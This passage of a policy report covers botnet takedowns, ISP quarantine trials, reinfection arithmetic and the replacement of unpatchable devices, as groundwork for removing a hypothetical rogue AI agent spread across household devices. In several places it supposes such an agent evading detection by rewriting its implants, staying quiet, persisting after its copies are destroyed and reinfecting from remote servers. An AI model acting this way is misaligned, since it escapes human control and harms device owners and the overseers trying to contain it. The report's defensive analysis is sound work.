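The largest such removal, of the Retadup worm, took place under French law. Retadup infected Windows PCs and used them mainly to mine cryptocurrency. The security company Avast found a flaw in how the worm communicated with its command server, which was in France. In July 2019 French police replaced that server with one that made every copy that connected to it delete itself. By late August they had cleaned more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. This was about 200 times the American total for PlugX, partly because the French police did not limit the clean-up to computers in France.

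In January 2021, German police took a similar step against Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver ransomware. *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (Newman, 2021) describes the operation but does not name the country. Police in a partner country gained access to Emotet's servers and replaced the malware with a file of their own, which infected PCs downloaded as a routine update. The file changed the malware's encryption keys and its list of servers, so each PC contacted the police instead of the criminals. It also contained a timer that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April.

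Investigators had identified about 1.6 million computers worldwide infected with Emotet, of which more than 45,000 appeared to be active in the United States. About 2,000 US computers received the file in the first three and a half weeks. The file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed. In November 2021 Emotet's operators began building a new botnet with the help of another botnet, Trickbot.

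The FBI had not placed the file on the server, and Newman asked for a warrant only "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that the American and foreign police were working jointly. So police in one country had altered software on thousands of computers in another, and the lawyers weren't sure this required a local judge's permission. In 2023 the Justice Department asked for nearly the same powers to copy encryption keys and server lists in its own operation against Qakbot, a botnet with a similar business (Justice Department, 2023).

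In 2018 Japan amended a law to let NICT, a state research institute, look for weak devices before anyone infects them. The institute can try common passwords on devices across the country, which would otherwise break the law against unauthorised access. Testing began in February 2019, and by June the institute had checked about 90 million addresses and logged in to 147 devices. Internet providers then contacted the owners. Either very few devices had the simplest passwords or the institute's list of about 100 combinations was too short. The institute can't change the password itself, so a device stays vulnerable if its owner ignores the warning.

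Canada has given comparable powers to an intelligence service. In May 2024 Justice Catherine Kane of the Federal Court allowed the Canadian Security Intelligence Service to alter, degrade and destroy the data of two foreign-run botnets on servers, routers, doorbells, cameras and televisions. She renewed the warrant that August. According to CKPG Today, the service had asked to "remove the compromised devices from Canada", meaning detach them from the botnets. The court found a clear and imminent threat to Canada and considered the measures necessary and proportionate. It required the service to destroy any personal data it collected by accident.

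The public learned of the warrant only in June 2026, through a redacted ruling. The Hacker News says it is unclear whether the owners ever found out that the service had accessed their devices. The application reportedly relied on internet addresses collected without a warrant, weeks after Canada's Supreme Court ruled that people can reasonably expect such addresses to stay private.

### The dispute over remote removal

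Critics of the American rule change objected that it would let the government hack the victims of a crime. The Justice Department replied in *Additional Considerations Regarding the Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* that the law already allowed searches of a victim's property and that it would be strange to forbid the police to search the scene of a crime. Investigators would typically use the searches to measure a botnet, warn owners or free their computers. The department answered the related charge of "mass hacking" by saying that the amendment only settled which court could hear a warrant application and did not change the constitutional limits on searches.

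This is correct about the wording of the rule, which made no new kind of search lawful, but the change had large practical effects. The department itself had said that applying to 94 courts at once would be close to impossible. Removing that obstacle let investigators carry out operations that they could not have carried out before.

The department also pointed out that people could challenge a warrant afterwards, for instance if prosecutors used the evidence at a trial. That safeguard is weak here. The operators of the KV botnet and of the GRU's networks work for foreign governments and are unlikely to face an American court. The router owners could complain, but they would have to know what had happened, and they would have little reason to hire a lawyer over a setting they could reverse themselves.

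The objection about notice is stronger. According to SecurityWeek, the owners of the infected computers did not know about the PlugX operation while it was running. In the KV case, the FBI asked to delay notice for up to 60 days. Delay has a good reason, since attackers who hear about a clean-up can change their malware before the clean-up reaches every device. But the eventual notice usually goes through an internet provider, and a customer can easily mistake it for a scam or leave it unopened. A cleaned KV router was safe only until its next restart, and an owner who missed the message would not know that it needed replacing. Late or ineffective notice is unfair to owners and makes reinfection more likely.

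Some critics feared that remote searches would damage victims' computers. The department conceded that every operation carries that risk, but said that it tests its tools and weighs the danger against the harm criminals are already doing. The record since then supports this answer. When it announced the KV, Moobot, Raptor Train, PlugX and TP-Link operations, the department reported that its commands did not affect the devices' normal functions, apart from shutting out the attackers. Most of that evidence comes from the government, however, and an owner whose router failed that week would probably not have connected the failure to the operation. The FBI also kept the risk low by choosing easy targets. It limited the KV operation to two brands whose models it had tested, and did not remove any other malware from those routers.

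No American warrant gives the FBI authority over devices in other countries. The KV and PlugX applications covered only machines in the United States, which agents identified by their internet addresses, a usually but not always reliable guide to a device's country. Elsewhere, the FBI depends on foreign police. Sekoia likewise let each country's authorities decide whether to have PlugX deleted there. The French action against Retadup shows that a single country can clean computers almost everywhere if it controls the command server. Other governments may have tolerated this because the worm was plainly criminal and nothing went wrong, but they might react differently if a foreign police force damaged hospital equipment.

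### What a warrant presupposes

American prosecutors seeking a warrant against a rogue AI agent would first have to connect it to a crime by a person. The American rule applies to investigations into violations of the hacking law, which punishes "whoever" knowingly damages a computer, and software is not a person under that law. If someone had released the agent on purpose, the case would be much like an ordinary botnet case. If the agent had escaped by accident, prosecutors might have to argue that a developer or user was responsible, or that they could not yet rule this out. A judge facing an emergency would probably accept such an argument, but no public ruling settles whether it is sufficient. Canada's power requires a threat to national security instead of a crime, though the only known warrant of its kind concerned botnets run by foreign states.

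The authorities also have to know which devices are infected. In the KV case, infected routers answered a command that a healthy router would ignore. In the PlugX case, each copy of the malware called a fixed address. Each method detects only one particular program. If a rogue AI agent rewrote the program that gave it access to some of the devices, those devices would no longer answer the old command, and investigators relying on it would conclude that the devices were clean.

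Defenders also need a safe command to send. They could stop Coreflood and make the KV malware and PlugX delete themselves because the malware's developers had built in those functions and defenders had found a way to use them. If malware accepts only commands signed with its author's key, as Conficker did, defenders can't use this method unless they obtain the key. Otherwise, they would have to log in to each device or exploit a flaw in it, and test that approach separately on every model. The FBI did this kind of testing for a few brands of router. A camera or TV box from an unknown manufacturer might have dozens of hardware versions, and a mistake could leave thousands of households with a device that no longer starts.

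Finally, the device has to be within the court's jurisdiction or in a country whose police will help. An American warrant like the one used against the KV botnet would not have covered Mirai's many infections in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam.

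## How infected devices get cleaned, and how many are infected again

Court-ordered operations reach only a small share of infected home devices. For most of the rest, an internet provider has to find the customer and persuade them to clean the device. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and its research partners in Japan.

Broadband providers matter to cleanup because most infected devices are on their networks. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) traced the addresses of Mirai infections from January 2016 to April 2018 and found over 87% of them in consumer broadband networks. Less than 1% were in hosting, educational and government networks.

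### From an internet address to a household

Since owners rarely notice an infection, someone outside the home usually has to detect it. Outsiders can detect an infected device when it contacts a sinkhole or scans the internet for new victims. Some scans reach a honeypot, a decoy that imitates a vulnerable device, or a darknet, a block of unused addresses where researchers record all incoming traffic. The Shadowserver Foundation collects these detections and sends internet providers a daily list of the infected addresses on their networks.

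The provider then checks its records to see which customer had the address at the time, since addresses can move between customers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) note in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that a German customer's address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months.

Providers never find out about many infections. At the European provider that worked with Çetin's team, the darknet showed about 150 infected addresses a day, but Shadowserver's list contained only around a tenth as many. The provider used only the list, so it did not know about the others.

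Even when the provider finds the right customer, it usually can't tell which device in the home is infected. Çetin and colleagues scanned their customers' connections from outside and could identify only 36% of the infected devices. The advice therefore has to suit almost anything. Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021), in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, describe the five steps that a Dutch provider gave its customers:

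1. Find the smart devices connected to the home network.
2. Change their passwords.
3. Restart them.
4. Reset the router to its factory settings.
5. Change the router's password.

Restarting the device removes Mirai, the new password helps prevent reinfection, and resetting the router removes settings that expose other devices to the internet. But if the provider hasn't identified a camera, it can't explain how to change the camera's password or say whether the maker has released an update.

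### Quarantine compared with email

A provider can email the customer or put the whole connection into quarantine, often called a walled garden. The provider in Çetin's study blocked everything except 41 domains, which included clean-up tools, webmail and online banking. Customers who tried to visit any other site saw a page about the infection. They could release themselves by filling in a form about the steps they had taken, unless they had already been in quarantine twice within 30 days. The provider released anyone still in quarantine after 30 days, and it had no way to check that a device was clean.

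Quarantine helps immediately, even if the customer does nothing, because it cuts the device off from its command server. If a rogue agent had infected the device, quarantine could contain it before anyone knew how to remove it.

Çetin and colleagues tested both methods between November 2017 and April 2018 by randomly assigning 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups. They counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if the data also showed no infection for the following 21 days.

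| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine clearly helped, but the groups were small. Email made no measurable difference. Only eight of the 16 people the researchers later interviewed from the email group remembered receiving the message. Email is plainly a poor substitute for quarantine, though a trial of this size could have missed a small benefit.

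Most surprisingly, 74% of infections cleared up among customers who received no notice. The most likely reason is that people switch devices off or unplug them, which removes Mirai whether or not they know it is there. About 37% of the infections in this group disappeared from the darknet data within an hour. Only 58% of infections cleared up among the same provider's business customers, who also received no notice, possibly because offices are more likely to leave their devices on all the time.

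Many quarantined customers misunderstood the problem. About a third told the provider that they had run a virus scanner on their PC, which can't clean an infected camera. But around 40% of quarantined customers disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who only got an email. Disconnecting the right device works even if the owner doesn't know how it was infected, at least until they plug it back in.

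Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues ran a similar trial with 177 Mirai-infected customers and surveyed 95 of them by phone about what they had done. Among those who had received a notice, 92% said they had taken at least one of the five steps, but only 24% had taken all five. The researchers estimate that following all the steps raised the probability of a successful clean-up by 32%, while other malware competing for devices in the same home lowered it by 54%. These estimates depend partly on what people remembered doing, but the effect of competing malware suggests that a home may have more than one infection to remove.

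Quarantine also causes problems for the provider and its customers. About half of the quarantined customers in Çetin's study called the help desk, compared with three of the 40 who received only an email. Some quarantined customers ran small businesses from home and lost income, and six customers threatened to cancel their contracts. The quarantine network sometimes filled up, even though the provider handled only a few infections a day.

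Most of the harm from an infected device falls on people outside the provider's network. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) cites a medium-sized provider that spent 1–2% of its revenue on security-related support calls. To get providers to quarantine millions of homes, governments would probably have to pay them or require it by law.

### Infections that survive a restart

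Cleanup results are likely to be better for Mirai than for malware that saves itself on the device. In *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me*, Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues (2022) studied QSnatch, which infects QNAP network storage devices. QSnatch alters the device's scheduled tasks so that it survives a restart, and changes the web address the device downloads new firmware from.

QNAP's instructions for removing the malware and securing the device listed 84 separate actions. A Dutch provider reduced these to nine steps for its customers, who had to download the firmware and a removal tool manually because the malware could interfere with the usual way of getting them.

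The researchers compared 228 customers who had QSnatch with 107 who had Mirai and 425 who had Windows malware. On average, QSnatch infections lasted five times as long as Mirai infections and three times as long as Windows malware infections. After 180 days, 30% of the QSnatch customers were still infected. Antivirus software can clean a PC without the owner noticing, and a power cut can clear Mirai, but QSnatch stays until someone deliberately removes it.

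The provider may have caused part of the delay. Some notices went out late because it was changing its notification system during the study. Rodríguez and colleagues found that customers tended to clean their devices soon after a notice arrived, so prompt and repeated notices might have shortened many of the infections.

The customers were also unusually capable. Most of the 57 the researchers interviewed rated their technical skills highly, and a majority worked in IT. They did not find the instructions especially difficult, though some put the job off until the weekend. The owner of a cheap TV box would probably find a similar procedure much harder, and the maker may not have published one.

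### What national clean-up centres achieved

Several governments and industry groups have set up national centres to help clean up infected devices. These centres typically collect reports of infections, pass them to providers and offer the public removal tools or a helpline. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten tested whether the centres had sped up the removal of Conficker, a Windows worm whose domains defenders had taken over in 2009. Its operators had abandoned it, so any decline in infections had to come mainly from people cleaning or replacing their computers.

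The researchers used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014, covering 62 countries. They measured infections by the average number of IP addresses seen per hour, because counting every address seen in a week would have exaggerated infections in countries where addresses change often. They estimated how quickly this average fell from its peak in each country.

Conficker infections declined by a median of 0.9% a week, or about 37% a year. At that rate, a botnet of one million machines would take almost ten years to shrink to 10,000. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, which suggests that the owners of infected computers were less likely than average to upgrade.

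Countries with leading national centres, including Germany, Japan and Australia, did no better than the rest (p = 0.54), but so few countries ran centres that the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. The level of computer development and the use of unlicensed software explained 78% of the variation in how widespread Conficker was at its peak, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows.

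Providers may have ignored Conficker because its operators could no longer use it. Asghari and colleagues argue that this was a mistake, since a computer with one old infection is probably open to others. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, also appeared in the Conficker data. The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared the lists day by day, a method less likely to mistake different computers for the same one.

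Two North American providers told the researchers that they had themselves warned customers about Conficker. Some customers ignored repeated notices, and others cleaned their computers, which were soon infected again. A rogue agent would presumably get more attention than an abandoned worm, but public interest might mostly fade once the immediate danger seemed over.

### The people who never come back

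People can also check their own devices. In February 2022, Yokohama National University launched a free website called "am I infected?", which tells visitors whether their internet address has recently shown signs of infection and whether any vulnerable devices are visible there. *Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues, 2025) reports that 114,747 people used the site in its first 27 months.

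The site found infections for 171 users and vulnerable devices for 417. Of the infected users, 67 came back for a valid second test, and 59 of them were clean. Of those with vulnerable devices, 151 came back, and 75 had fixed at least one problem. These success rates of 88% and 50% leave out everyone who did not return. They may overstate how many users succeeded, because people who had fixed their device had more reason to check again than those who had given up or forgotten about it.

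The true rate could be anywhere from 35% (if none of the missing users had solved the problem) to 95% (if all of them had) for infections, and from 18% to 82% for vulnerabilities.

A follow-up survey suggests that some, but not all, of the vulnerable devices the site had not confirmed as fixed had been repaired. Of 49 people with such devices, 25 said they had completed the repair, and 16 of those had not tested again. Another 20 had not tried anything, often because they didn't know how or because a replacement cost too much. The survey has a similar bias, since only a quarter of the people contacted replied.

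The users were also unusual. Many had heard about the site in the news and cared enough to visit it, so a typical household might do worse. The site could recognise an infection only if the device had contacted one of the researchers' honeypots or darknets in the previous 24 hours. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss malware that spreads slowly or keeps quiet, as a cautious agent might.

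The gap between 88% and 50% is still informative, because a restart may clear an infection without fixing the vulnerability that allowed it. Some of the 59 clean users may therefore have had devices that were as easy to infect as before.

### Reinfection in the laboratory and in homes

To see how fast a cleaned device could be infected again, Çetin's team infected seven devices with Mirai, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet with their original passwords. The router was reinfected in less than two minutes on average, the printer in 19 minutes and the slowest of three storage devices in 47 minutes. Only the camera stayed clean for 48 hours, because it refused all logins for half an hour after each wrong password. If the printer's owner took three days to clean it each time, it would be infected more than 99% of the time.

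In customers' homes, however, reinfection was rare. Çetin and colleagues followed 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, and found that only five were infected again in the next five months. They call the low reinfection rate a mystery. The customers may have unplugged the device for good, or blocked the malware's route in when they reset the router. But neither explains why most customers who received no notice also stayed clean for weeks. Other malware that the researchers couldn't detect might have taken over some of the devices, although they found no evidence of this.

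*MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, 2026) shows that new infections keep up with clean-up in Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices. In late 2023 someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent the botnet an update designed to shut it down. The researchers monitored it for ten months in 2025 and still found about 12,500 infected devices a day.

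Half of the infections lasted less than about ten hours, and the average was two days. The total stayed roughly level, so several thousand new infections a day must have been replacing those that ended. Mohammed and colleagues found no new versions of the malware and no new instructions from its operators. The malware was still spreading through old, unfixed flaws in devices.

The data can't show how many of these were repeat infections, because Mozi gives a device a new identifier with each infection. Some were probably devices that had just come online. At one Pakistani provider, the number of addresses sending out the malware jumped from 4 to 1,014 in September 2025, perhaps because customers had connected old equipment.

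Mozi has survived even though nobody appears to be running it. If a rogue agent left a similar program on household devices, the program could keep spreading after defenders had destroyed every copy of the agent's model. An agent that appeared later might then find thousands of devices ready to use.

### The arithmetic of reinfection

A simple model shows why cleaning devices can fail to reduce an outbreak. It divides devices into those that are infected and those that are clean but vulnerable. Ghosh and Kumar credit Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White with first applying it to malware in 1991.

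Let *i* be the share of devices that are infected. The infection rate, β, is the number of devices that one infected device would infect per day if all the others were clean and vulnerable. The cleaning rate, γ, is the share of infected devices that people clean each day. If cleaned devices can be infected again immediately, then:

daily change in *i* = β × *i* × (1 − *i*) − γ × *i*

The first part counts new infections, which slow down as fewer clean devices remain. The second part counts cleaned devices. The outbreak levels off when the two are equal, which happens when β × (1 − *i*) = γ, or:

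*i* = 1 − γ/β

With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, the infected share settles at 1 − γ/β, or 75%. In a population of 100,000 devices, 75,000 would be infected at any time. People would clean 3,750 devices every day, and the malware would infect another 3,750. After a month, people would have done more than 110,000 clean-ups, and 75,000 devices would still be infected.

Cleaning faster helps, but it has to be much faster to end the outbreak. The table keeps β at 0.2.

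| Share of infected devices cleaned per day | Average length of an infection | Share infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 days | 75% |
| 10% | 10 days | 50% |
| 15% | About 7 days | 25% |
| 20% | 5 days | 0% |

Cleaning works much better if it also fixes the vulnerability that let the malware in, because the malware then can't infect the device again. Suppose the outbreak has settled at 75% of devices infected, and people keep cleaning 5% of infected devices a day but now also secure them. The infected share would fall below 1% in a little over three months and to one device in 100,000 in about eight months.

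In this example, the outbreak dies out once fewer than a quarter of the devices are still open to infection, because each infected device then infects fewer than one other, on average, before someone cleans it. Defenders could therefore leave some devices unsecured, such as those that have no fix and would have to be replaced. But the protection has to last, and Ghosh and Kumar's fuller model also includes new devices with factory passwords, which can keep an outbreak going.

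The simple model assumes that any device can infect any other, although many home devices sit behind routers that block incoming connections. It also treats all infected devices as equally good at spreading the malware. *Optimal Control of Malware Propagation in IoT Networks* (Jafar, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls this equal treatment the key limitation of existing models. In practice, a few well-connected devices may cause most of the infections, and cleaning those first could work better than the formula predicts.

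Asghari and colleagues tried standard epidemic models on their Conficker data and abandoned them. These models assume constant rates, which is hard to defend over six years, and for some countries quite different rates fitted the data equally well. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why closing the hole matters than for predicting how many devices will be infected on a given date.

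Two of the assumptions are especially doubtful for a rogue agent. The model assumes that only infected devices can infect others, so an outbreak ends once no device is infected, but an agent running on a server elsewhere could start it again. The model also assumes that a repaired device stays safe, which would be false if the agent found a new way in.

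## Devices that no update can reach

Some devices have no fix that would keep them from being infected again. Defenders can block such a device's traffic, replace it, disable it remotely or persuade its owner to stop using it. These measures have taken anything from a few filters at an internet provider to billions of dollars.

### TV boxes infected before sale

BADBOX 2.0 is a botnet made up largely of cheap Android devices sold with malware already installed. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) calls it the largest known botnet of internet-connected TVs and puts it at over 10 million devices. According to the FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity*, the botnet also includes projectors, digital picture frames and car entertainment systems. Some devices pick up the malware during set-up, when the owner has to download an infected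 app.

A factory reset doesn't remove malware pre-installed in a device's firmware, because it leaves the firmware unchanged. *Malware can be hidden in a device* (2025), a notice from Finland's national cybersecurity centre (NCSC-FI), explains that in the worst cases the malware is in a write-protected part of the firmware. Normal updates can't change that part, and only the manufacturer can rewrite it.

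A device's manufacturer may be the one that compromised it. *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals* (Arntz, 2026) reports that Videostrong, the manufacturer, planted a backdoor in more than 1.3 million boxes and sold criminals access to them. Owners would have little reason to trust an update from that company.

Defenders have therefore concentrated on cutting the devices off. CyberSec24's *BADBOX Malware Returns on Cheap Android Streaming Devices* (2026) says defenders cut off more than 500,000 BADBOX 2.0 devices from their control servers, about a twentieth of Google's total, and that Google removed 24 related apps from its store. Google also set Play Protect to block BADBOX apps automatically, but as in the NetNut case, that doesn't help uncertified boxes.

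Google sued the unidentified operators of the BADBOX 2.0 botnet in July 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Google and the FBI were still looking for them the following January. By then, the criminals behind Kimwolf had shared a screenshot suggesting that they had broken into BADBOX 2.0's control panel. Anyone who takes over the servers behind a factory-installed backdoor can use it, and that could include an AI agent.

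On 18 November 2026 the security company HUMAN disclosed a successor, BADBOX 3.0. It made TV boxes play adverts without showing them on the screen, and at its peak it produced about 40 billion advertising requests a day, according to Ernicke in *BadBox 3.0*. *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (Zorz, 2026) describes how it also sells access to the owners' connections.

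### Blocking devices and taking them out of use

Blocking takes little effort and doesn't require the owner to do anything. In December 2024, Germany's cybersecurity agency had large internet providers redirect the traffic of about 30,000 devices infected with the original BADBOX. The devices could still play films but could no longer reach the malware's operators.

An internet provider usually can't single out one TV box in a home, so it has to block known command servers or quarantine the whole connection. If nobody can clean the device, either measure has to last as long as the device stays in use.

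Taking the device out of use is a more permanent solution. NCSC-FI told Finns to disconnect an infected device and take it to an electronic waste collection point if the manufacturer offered no official fix. Selling the device or giving it away would just move the foothold to another home. In the same notice, NCSC-FI said that Estonia, a country of about 1.4 million people, had found more than 7,000 devices infected with BADBOX 2.0.

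The FBI was more cautious and asked the public to "consider disconnecting suspicious devices". Its warning signs included an unfamiliar brand, advertising that promised free content, and instructions to turn off Play Protect, but it said no single sign was proof. An owner therefore has to decide on weak evidence whether to throw away a working box and pay for another. Self-interest might persuade owners to disconnect a device, since the FBI warned in March 2026 that when criminals route their traffic through a home, the owner can appear responsible.

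After the 2026 operation against the GRU's TP-Link network, the Justice Department similarly advised router owners to check a list of unsupported products to see whether their router might need replacing. A household can ignore this advice, unlike a federal agency under a CISA order.

### Replacing equipment

Barracuda Networks sells an appliance that scans an organisation's email for malware. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the company found a previously unknown flaw in the appliance on 19 May 2023 and sent a fix to all affected devices the next day. Attackers had apparently been using the flaw since October 2022. On 6 June Barracuda told customers to replace every compromised appliance immediately, whether or not it had the fix. Computer Weekly reported that the fix was insufficient.

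The fix closed the flaw but could not undo what attackers might have done in the previous seven months. Customers who replaced the hardware did not have to work out where on each appliance an implant might have survived, but they still had to check everything connected to the appliances. CISA's *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) urged customers to replace the appliance and search for signs of the intruders.

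Barracuda could contact its customers, which the maker of a TV box usually can't do. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2023-2868* (2023), affected customers would see a notice in the appliance's interface, though an intruder might be able to suppress it.

The best public figures on the cost of replacing equipment nationwide come from the US programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from telephone and internet networks. A law signed in March 2020 set up the programme because the government considered the two Chinese companies' equipment a security risk. Carriers didn't have to find malware in a device before removing it.

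The carriers' approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, but Congress initially provided only $1.9 billion. In December 2024, it let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, borrow the remaining $3.08 billion. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) says that most carriers then had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By mid-June, carriers had certified the work complete for 53 of 126 applications, all from carriers with no more than two million customers when they applied. Most of the others got extensions. Level 3, a larger carrier that joined later, has until May 2027 and received less than a third of its estimated costs.

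The total had been 13 six months earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The increase suggests that full funding and a firm deadline made a large difference. Carriers still faced obstacles. In the latest 80 progress reports, about 35% of carriers described trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months before. About 15% reported labour shortages, 15% bad weather, and 11% problems with permits or site access.

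The FCC also had to check the work. In May 2026 it proposed a $14,000 penalty against one company for refusing to let inspectors into two of its premises.

Home devices would be much cheaper to replace. At $55 each, the price of the boxes in Anthropic's experiment, 10 million new TV boxes would cost $550 million, about a ninth of the carriers' estimate. But the carriers knew what equipment they had and where it was. With TV boxes, most of the difficulty would be finding the owners and getting them to give up the old box. A sudden order for 10 million could also run into the same supply problems the carriers had.

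### Disabling devices remotely

Someone who can break into an insecure device may also be able to brick it, which means damaging its software so badly that it stops working. This removes the rogue agent's foothold without the owner's cooperation, but the owner loses the device.

A vigilante calling himself the Janit0r used malware named BrickerBot to destroy insecure devices. The security company F5 says the project allegedly began in November 2016 and aimed to destroy the devices before criminals could add them to botnets like Mirai. When he announced his retirement in December 2017, he claimed to have bricked 10 million devices.

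Nobody has confirmed the figure of 10 million devices. ICS-CERT's *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017), a US government alert, had no information on how many devices the attacks involved. F5 noticed a lull in attacks on small devices that year and speculated that vigilantes might have caused it, but lacked the data to tell. It also called 10 million "barely a blip" beside the 8.4 billion connected devices forecast for 2017. Most of those devices were never easy targets, so the comparison understates BrickerBot's possible reach. Ten million would be more than 16 times Mirai's peak. Even so, Mirai's descendants kept finding devices to infect for years afterwards.

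F5 condemned the project as illegal and pointed out that it would achieve nothing if owners replaced a bricked device with an equally insecure one. Many owners probably did, since they could not tell why the old one had failed.

BrickerBot may also have contributed to an outage at Sierra Tel, a small Californian internet provider whose customers lost internet and telephone service on 10 April 2017. The company told them to bring their modems to its offices, but Tripwire, another security company, reports that replacements quickly ran out and people had to leave their modems and wait. According to SC Media's *IoT malware turf war takes out innocent ISP provider*, Sierra Tel needed nearly two weeks to repair them all. The Janit0r said BrickerBot had been active on the network, but that other malware had just infected the same modems and might have caused some of the trouble.

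The damage in India that July is even harder to measure. In *Was It "BrickerBot"?*, Bose says about 60,000 modems were affected at the state-run provider BSNL and questions whether BrickerBot was responsible. According to the Deccan Herald, BSNL said "a few thousand subscribers" were affected. It said it was restoring their service by reconfiguring the modems, so at least some of the modems were repairable.

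Between 25 and 27 October 2023, a much larger attack permanently disabled hundreds of thousands of one American provider's home and small-office routers, according to *The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024), a report by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen. The number of the provider's devices visible on the internet fell by 49%. Black Lotus Labs did not name the provider, but heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of routers of a US provider destroyed* identifies it as Windstream. The attacker and the motive remain unknown.

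The total of 600,000 routers given in many press reports may be too high. In a June 2024 revision, Black Lotus Labs wrote that the attack had mainly affected ActionTec routers. Other models may have disappeared from its scans because the provider was taking steps to limit the damage.

Resetting the routers did not fix them. Security Boulevard's *‘Pumpkin Eclipse’* (2024) describes customers telling each other online that Windstream wanted the broken routers returned in exchange for new ones, because a remote fix did not seem possible. CircleID's *Mystery Malware Takes Down 600,000 Windstream Routers in Coordinated Attack* (2024) reports that one customer put the losses from the outage at more than $1,500. Much of Windstream's territory was rural, and Black Lotus Labs warned that people there might have lost contact with emergency services, clinics might have lost access to patient records,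 and farmers might have lost crop data during the harvest.

A government that bricked routers to remove an AI agent would still have to replace them, and households would be offline while they waited. Bricking would be faster than physically removing the devices first. The Windstream routers failed within three days, while the carriers have spent years removing Huawei and ZTE equipment. But bricking a router would not disinfect a TV box behind it, which would go back online as soon as the new router arrived.

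### Equipment that has to keep running

Switching off or permanently disabling some devices would put people in danger. A hospital may need an infected patient monitor the same night, and a factory controller may be regulating a process that takes days to shut down safely. Such equipment often stays in service for well over a decade. Hospitals also can't freely change a medical device's software, because changes may need the manufacturer's approval and new safety tests.

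Operators usually isolate a device they can't update. They list the few machines it has to communicate with, put it on a separate part of the network and set a firewall to block traffic to or from any other machine. An infusion pump, for example, may need to reach only the hospital server that stores its drug settings. Some industrial plants use a one-way link, hardware that lets readings out but physically can't carry commands in.

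ICS-CERT's alert similarly advises operators to keep industrial controllers off the public internet, behind firewalls and separate from the office network. It warns that a secure remote connection is only as safe as the device at the other end, so an engineer's infected laptop could bring the intruder back. It also warns that control systems often include internet-connected devices installed without the owner's knowledge. A firewall gives little protection if one of these devices bypasses it.

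Isolating a controller would cut off an agent's implant from its instructions, but changes the agent had already made, such as an altered alarm limit, would remain until someone found them. Isolation can also fail. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached computers that had no internet connection, most likely on USB sticks.

Isolation also slows ordinary work. Engineers who used to adjust a pump remotely have to drive to it, and nurses may have to copy readings by hand. During the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017, some British hospitals disconnected equipment as a precaution, and the health service cancelled thousands of appointments. A hospital can work like that for a few days, but it might have to do so for months if nobody can remove the agent.

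### Rules on product support

Governments have begun to require longer support and better security for new devices. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026. Edge devices are the routers, firewalls and similar equipment that connect an organisation's network to the internet.

| Rule | Main requirement | State in December 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected time in use if shorter | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws since September 2026; most other duties start on 11 December 2027 | Products put on the market before that date, apart from the reporting duty; medical devices and cars, which have their own rules |
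| UK product security law | No shared factory passwords; a published minimum period for updates | In force since April 2024 | Devices sold earlier; medical devices, smart meters and most computers |
| CISA directive on unsupported edge devices | Federal agencies must list and remove them | Issued in February 2026, with 12 to 18 months for removal | Households, companies, and state and local governments |
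| FCC restriction on foreign-made home routers | No approval of new models without an exemption | Introduced in March 2026 | Models approved earlier, including those already in homes |

The British ban on shared passwords addresses the weakness that let Mirai spread. But the law sets no minimum length for support, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing a very short period. The EU's requirement of five years of support is an improvement, but many people keep a router for longer, and neither law would make a device safe after its support ended.

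The United States has no general law that requires manufacturers to update home routers. Its Cyber Trust Mark, a label intended to show buyers how long support will last, is voluntary. The FCC restricts routers based on where they are made, which has little to do with how long their makers will support them. The FCC had to temporarily waive part of its rules so that manufacturers could keep updating the foreign-made routers that people already owned. Without the waiver, the restriction, which was intended to improve security, could have left millions of devices unpatchable.

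The sellers of infected TV boxes are also the least likely to obey these rules. The EU law makes importers responsible too, so the authorities can pursue a company if they can't reach the manufacturer. That helps less when a customer orders a box directly from a seller abroad, who may have changed names by the time anyone complains.

Devices already in homes will take years to wear out. A router put on the EU market in November 2027 could still be in use in 2037, and the Cyber Resilience Act would never have required its maker to update it.

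## Where an AI agent differs from a botnet

The operations described so far targeted software that people had written and controlled, which gave defenders several advantages. The malware usually stayed the same long enough for them to study it, and it got in through weaknesses that they could list and, on some devices, fix. Police could look for the person running it, and a criminal might give up once it stopped making money. An AI agent could remove some of these advantages, though it would also need things that a botnet doesn't.

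### The case that an agent would be harder to remove

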